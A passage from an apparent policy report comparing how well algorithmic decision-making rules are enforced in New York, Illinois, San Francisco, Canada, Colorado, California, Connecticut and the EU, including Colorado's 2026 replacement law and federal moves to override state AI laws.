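An employer in New York can publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the tool. California publishes how accurate pretrial tools are for each group but has no penalty for poor results. In Canada, the impact score can require a human to make the final decision, but a member of the public who disagrees with the assessment has no way to change the impact level.

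Published material has had an effect when someone with the power or motive to act has used it. The San Francisco police department's own report supplied the only official list of breaches of the ban. The French family benefits fund released source code in January during a lawsuit against its score. A published ratio could help a rejected applicant in New York sue, which gives employers a reason to keep poor results private.

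### The checker lacks staff, powers or the will to look

Oversight was limited in all four places, for different reasons. Illinois's commerce department cannot demand a list of the employers that use interview software, and New York's task force could not get a list of the city's own systems. San Francisco's technology committee had only three full-time staff. In Canada, any sanction would come from ministers in the same government that runs the system.

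New York's consumer department has inspectors and can impose fines, but it chose to wait for complaints. French and Dutch courts have ample powers, and a Dutch court used them against SyRI, but courts can act only when someone sues.

These weaknesses reinforce each other, because an organisation that wrongly exempts itself also sends no notice, and a regulator that waits for complaints then receives none.

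### How much eight cases can show

Eight cases cannot prove that these gaps cause weak compliance, because the rules also differ in subject, legal system and age. Researchers and auditors may also be more likely to examine rules that already seem to be working badly. In most cases nobody knows how many systems the rule covers, so a low count of assessments or audits could mean either that breaches are widespread or that the rule covers few systems.

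Comparisons within one place are more informative. Two Illinois statutes applied to the same kind of interview software. The one that offered damages led to nearly four years of litigation, while the one without a remedy led to three empty reports. One San Francisco ordinance imposed both a ban and reporting duties on the police. The police did not dispute that they had breached the ban, whereas many of the required policies were still missing six years later.

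These pairs suggest that a rule gets tested when someone knows about a breach and has something to gain by acting on it. They do not show how much compliance would rise if a legislature added damages or inspectors. The Illinois privacy law is older than the interview act and covers far more than job interviews, so its damages may not be the only reason people used it.

### Did the rules constrain anything?

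Critics hold that these rules make automated tools look legitimate without limiting them. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a comparison of AI laws in five jurisdictions, argues that loose use of the term "AI regulation" gives the public a false sense of safety. It is concerned with voluntary guidelines mistaken for law, but a binding law can mislead in the same way if nobody enforces it. One auditor in New York marked tools as "passed" on very incomplete data, and HireVue tried to use the Illinois interview act as a defense against the biometric privacy law.

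The critics' best evidence is that older, general laws constrained algorithmic decisions more than the new rules did. The Dutch court relied on a human rights convention from 1950, and the suit against HireVue relied on a privacy statute from 2008. HireVue stopped analyzing faces after a public outcry and a complaint to the federal consumer regulator, without any enforcement under the Illinois act.

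Defenders reply that the rules produced a vocabulary, a body of data and some institutions with little burden. Before New York's hiring law, outsiders had no collection of audits to examine, and the later findings about missing data and miscalculated ratios all came from documents that the law made public. New York's council has since voted for a permanent algorithms office, and the Netherlands has a supervisor for algorithms. Defenders also argue that heavier duties would have failed politically or led to software being used in secret. The 2017 New York bill on source code lost every disclosure duty before it passed, and police in San Francisco and Austin responded to outright bans by sending photos to other agencies.

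The defenders are right about the data, but the record only partly supports their claim about heavier duties. Employers hid audits under a light rule too. Portland passed a ban with damages of $1,000 a day, and Illinois's 2026 amendment to its Human Rights Act makes employers liable for AI with discriminatory effects. Colorado is a better test because it passed much heavier duties and then withdrew them.

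### Colorado's 2024 act and its replacement

According to the employment law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026), Colorado's act would have required employers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, assess the risks of their systems and tell people when software would play a part in decisions such as hiring or dismissal. Those duties would have narrowed several of the gaps, especially the lack of any obligation to act on a bad result.

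The act never took effect. In August 2025 the legislature moved its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, arguing among other things that it compelled speech by making companies build the state's views into their systems. The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then joined them in asking the court to pause the case, and on 27 April the court suspended enforcement. Four days later senators introduced a replacement. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and the governor signed it on 14 May.

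The law firm Taft reports in *Colorado Act Legislation* that many in the technology industry had expected the 2024 act to make companies avoid doing business in the state. *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, from the state's Senate Democrats, quotes the replacement's sponsors, who say it balances consumer protection against the burden on business. The episode supports the defenders' view that heavy duties are politically fragile. But industry pressure coincided with a federal lawsuit, so the episode does not show that industry opposition alone would have been enough to get the act replaced.

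The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to software that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. To meet that test, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

A landlord in Denver must tell applicants before using tenant-screening software, though a prominent link or posting is enough. If the landlord rejects a woman after the software gives her a low score, the landlord must, within 30 days, describe the decision and the software's role in it, and explain how she can learn the product's name, its developer and the sources of her data. If the software used someone else's eviction, she can have the record corrected, but not the score. She can also ask for a review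 by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision and does not simply follow the software, but the landlord has to offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

This is more than any of the early US rules gives a rejected applicant. But the new law also eliminates the duty to prevent discrimination, along with the required risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Ordinary discrimination law still applies. The new law allocates fault between the developer and the user of a tool, and voids contract terms that would shield either from liability for its own discrimination.

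Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and affected people get no new right to sue. Until 2030 a company generally has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can bring a case, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly or a correction is impossible. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of an extra post, about two days' work a week. One provision improves on New York's hiring law by requiring the attorney general to report each year, from 2028, how many cases the office filed and how many companies failed to correct a violation in time.

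Much depends on rules that the Colorado Attorney General must adopt before 1 January, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The August draft proposed detailed standards for when software materially influences a decision and what counts as meaningful human review, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of the October draft went beyond the statute, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The xAI case also remains open, and the company may seek a new order blocking the law once the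 rules are final.

### California, Connecticut and the European Union

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and they also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. Their main limit is the definition of a covered system. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the software must "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

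The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including software for hiring, public benefits and parts of policing. Its high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that safety law already covers, as National Law Review reported that month. The amendment is separate from the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR.

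The table shows how the three laws apply to a résumé score that a recruiter sees beside the application but does not have to give any fixed weight. New York's hiring law probably does not cover such a score.

| | Colorado | California privacy rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2027 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| Covers the score? | Yes, if it affects the outcome | No, if the recruiter is genuinely involved | Yes, because evaluating candidates is a listed use |
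| What a rejected applicant can learn | The software's role, within 30 days | Nothing under these rules, if they do not cover the score | That the employer used the system and, on request, its role |
| Duty to look for bias | None | None for a score outside the rules | Developers must examine their data for bias |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Privacy agency and attorney general | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

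The later laws have made the most progress on notice. Colorado's law gives people an explanation when a decision goes against them and they have a reason to use it. California's rules require advance notice for the software they cover, along with either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human, though some hiring tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate are exempt.

All three still let organizations judge whether the rules apply to their own systems. A landlord who decides that a tenant score is trivial will not send a notice, and a California business can avoid the rules by adding a qualified reviewer. The review may help applicants, or a recruiter may just click through the scores, and an outsider will struggle to tell which. The EU's list narrows the problem. A developer can still claim that a listed system has no material influence on decisions, but the 2024 text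 required it to document and register that claim, and denied the exemption to systems that profile people. A similar register in Illinois and New York would have shown which employers or vendors believed they were exempt.

Some newer rules also give test results a legal effect. Since October 2025, California agencies that investigate discrimination by automated systems may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, or its absence. Connecticut's 2026 law lets courts weigh such testing and bars employers from using the technology as a defence. That bar addresses a concern raised about Illinois's interview act, that companies would blame the software. By contrast, Texas's AI law has since January required proof that an employer intended to discriminate.

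Courts are also extending older law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge has let discrimination claims proceed against a vendor of applicant-screening software, and in June 2026 held that California's employment law may protect applicants outside California because Workday runs the tools from there. Epstein Becker Green reports a May ruling that legal privilege may cover bias tests that Workday's lawyers commissioned, though not the underlying data. Such privilege lets a company keep its bias tests private, whereas New York's law requires it to publish results.

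None of the three laws in the table has an enforcement record yet, so this comparison covers only what they require.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge or override state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome, or to withhold money over them. The Justice Department formed a task force for this in January. By about September the task force had not brought its own case against any state law, although the department had joined xAI's suit. In March the White House asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens", a recommendation with no legal force. According to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), an administration proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already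 repealed.

Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI rules. An earlier attempt at a moratorium failed, and in November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering another through the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank. The main proposal since then is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it preserves states' authority over how organisations use AI, and over general privacy, civil rights and consumer law.

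*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal plan yet for the safety of the most advanced models, but argues that it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws. That objection concerns laws on developing models, while the US rules compared here govern how software is used in decisions. Epstein Becker Green expects the employment laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois, and New York City's hiring-audit law, to survive if Congress passes the draft as written.
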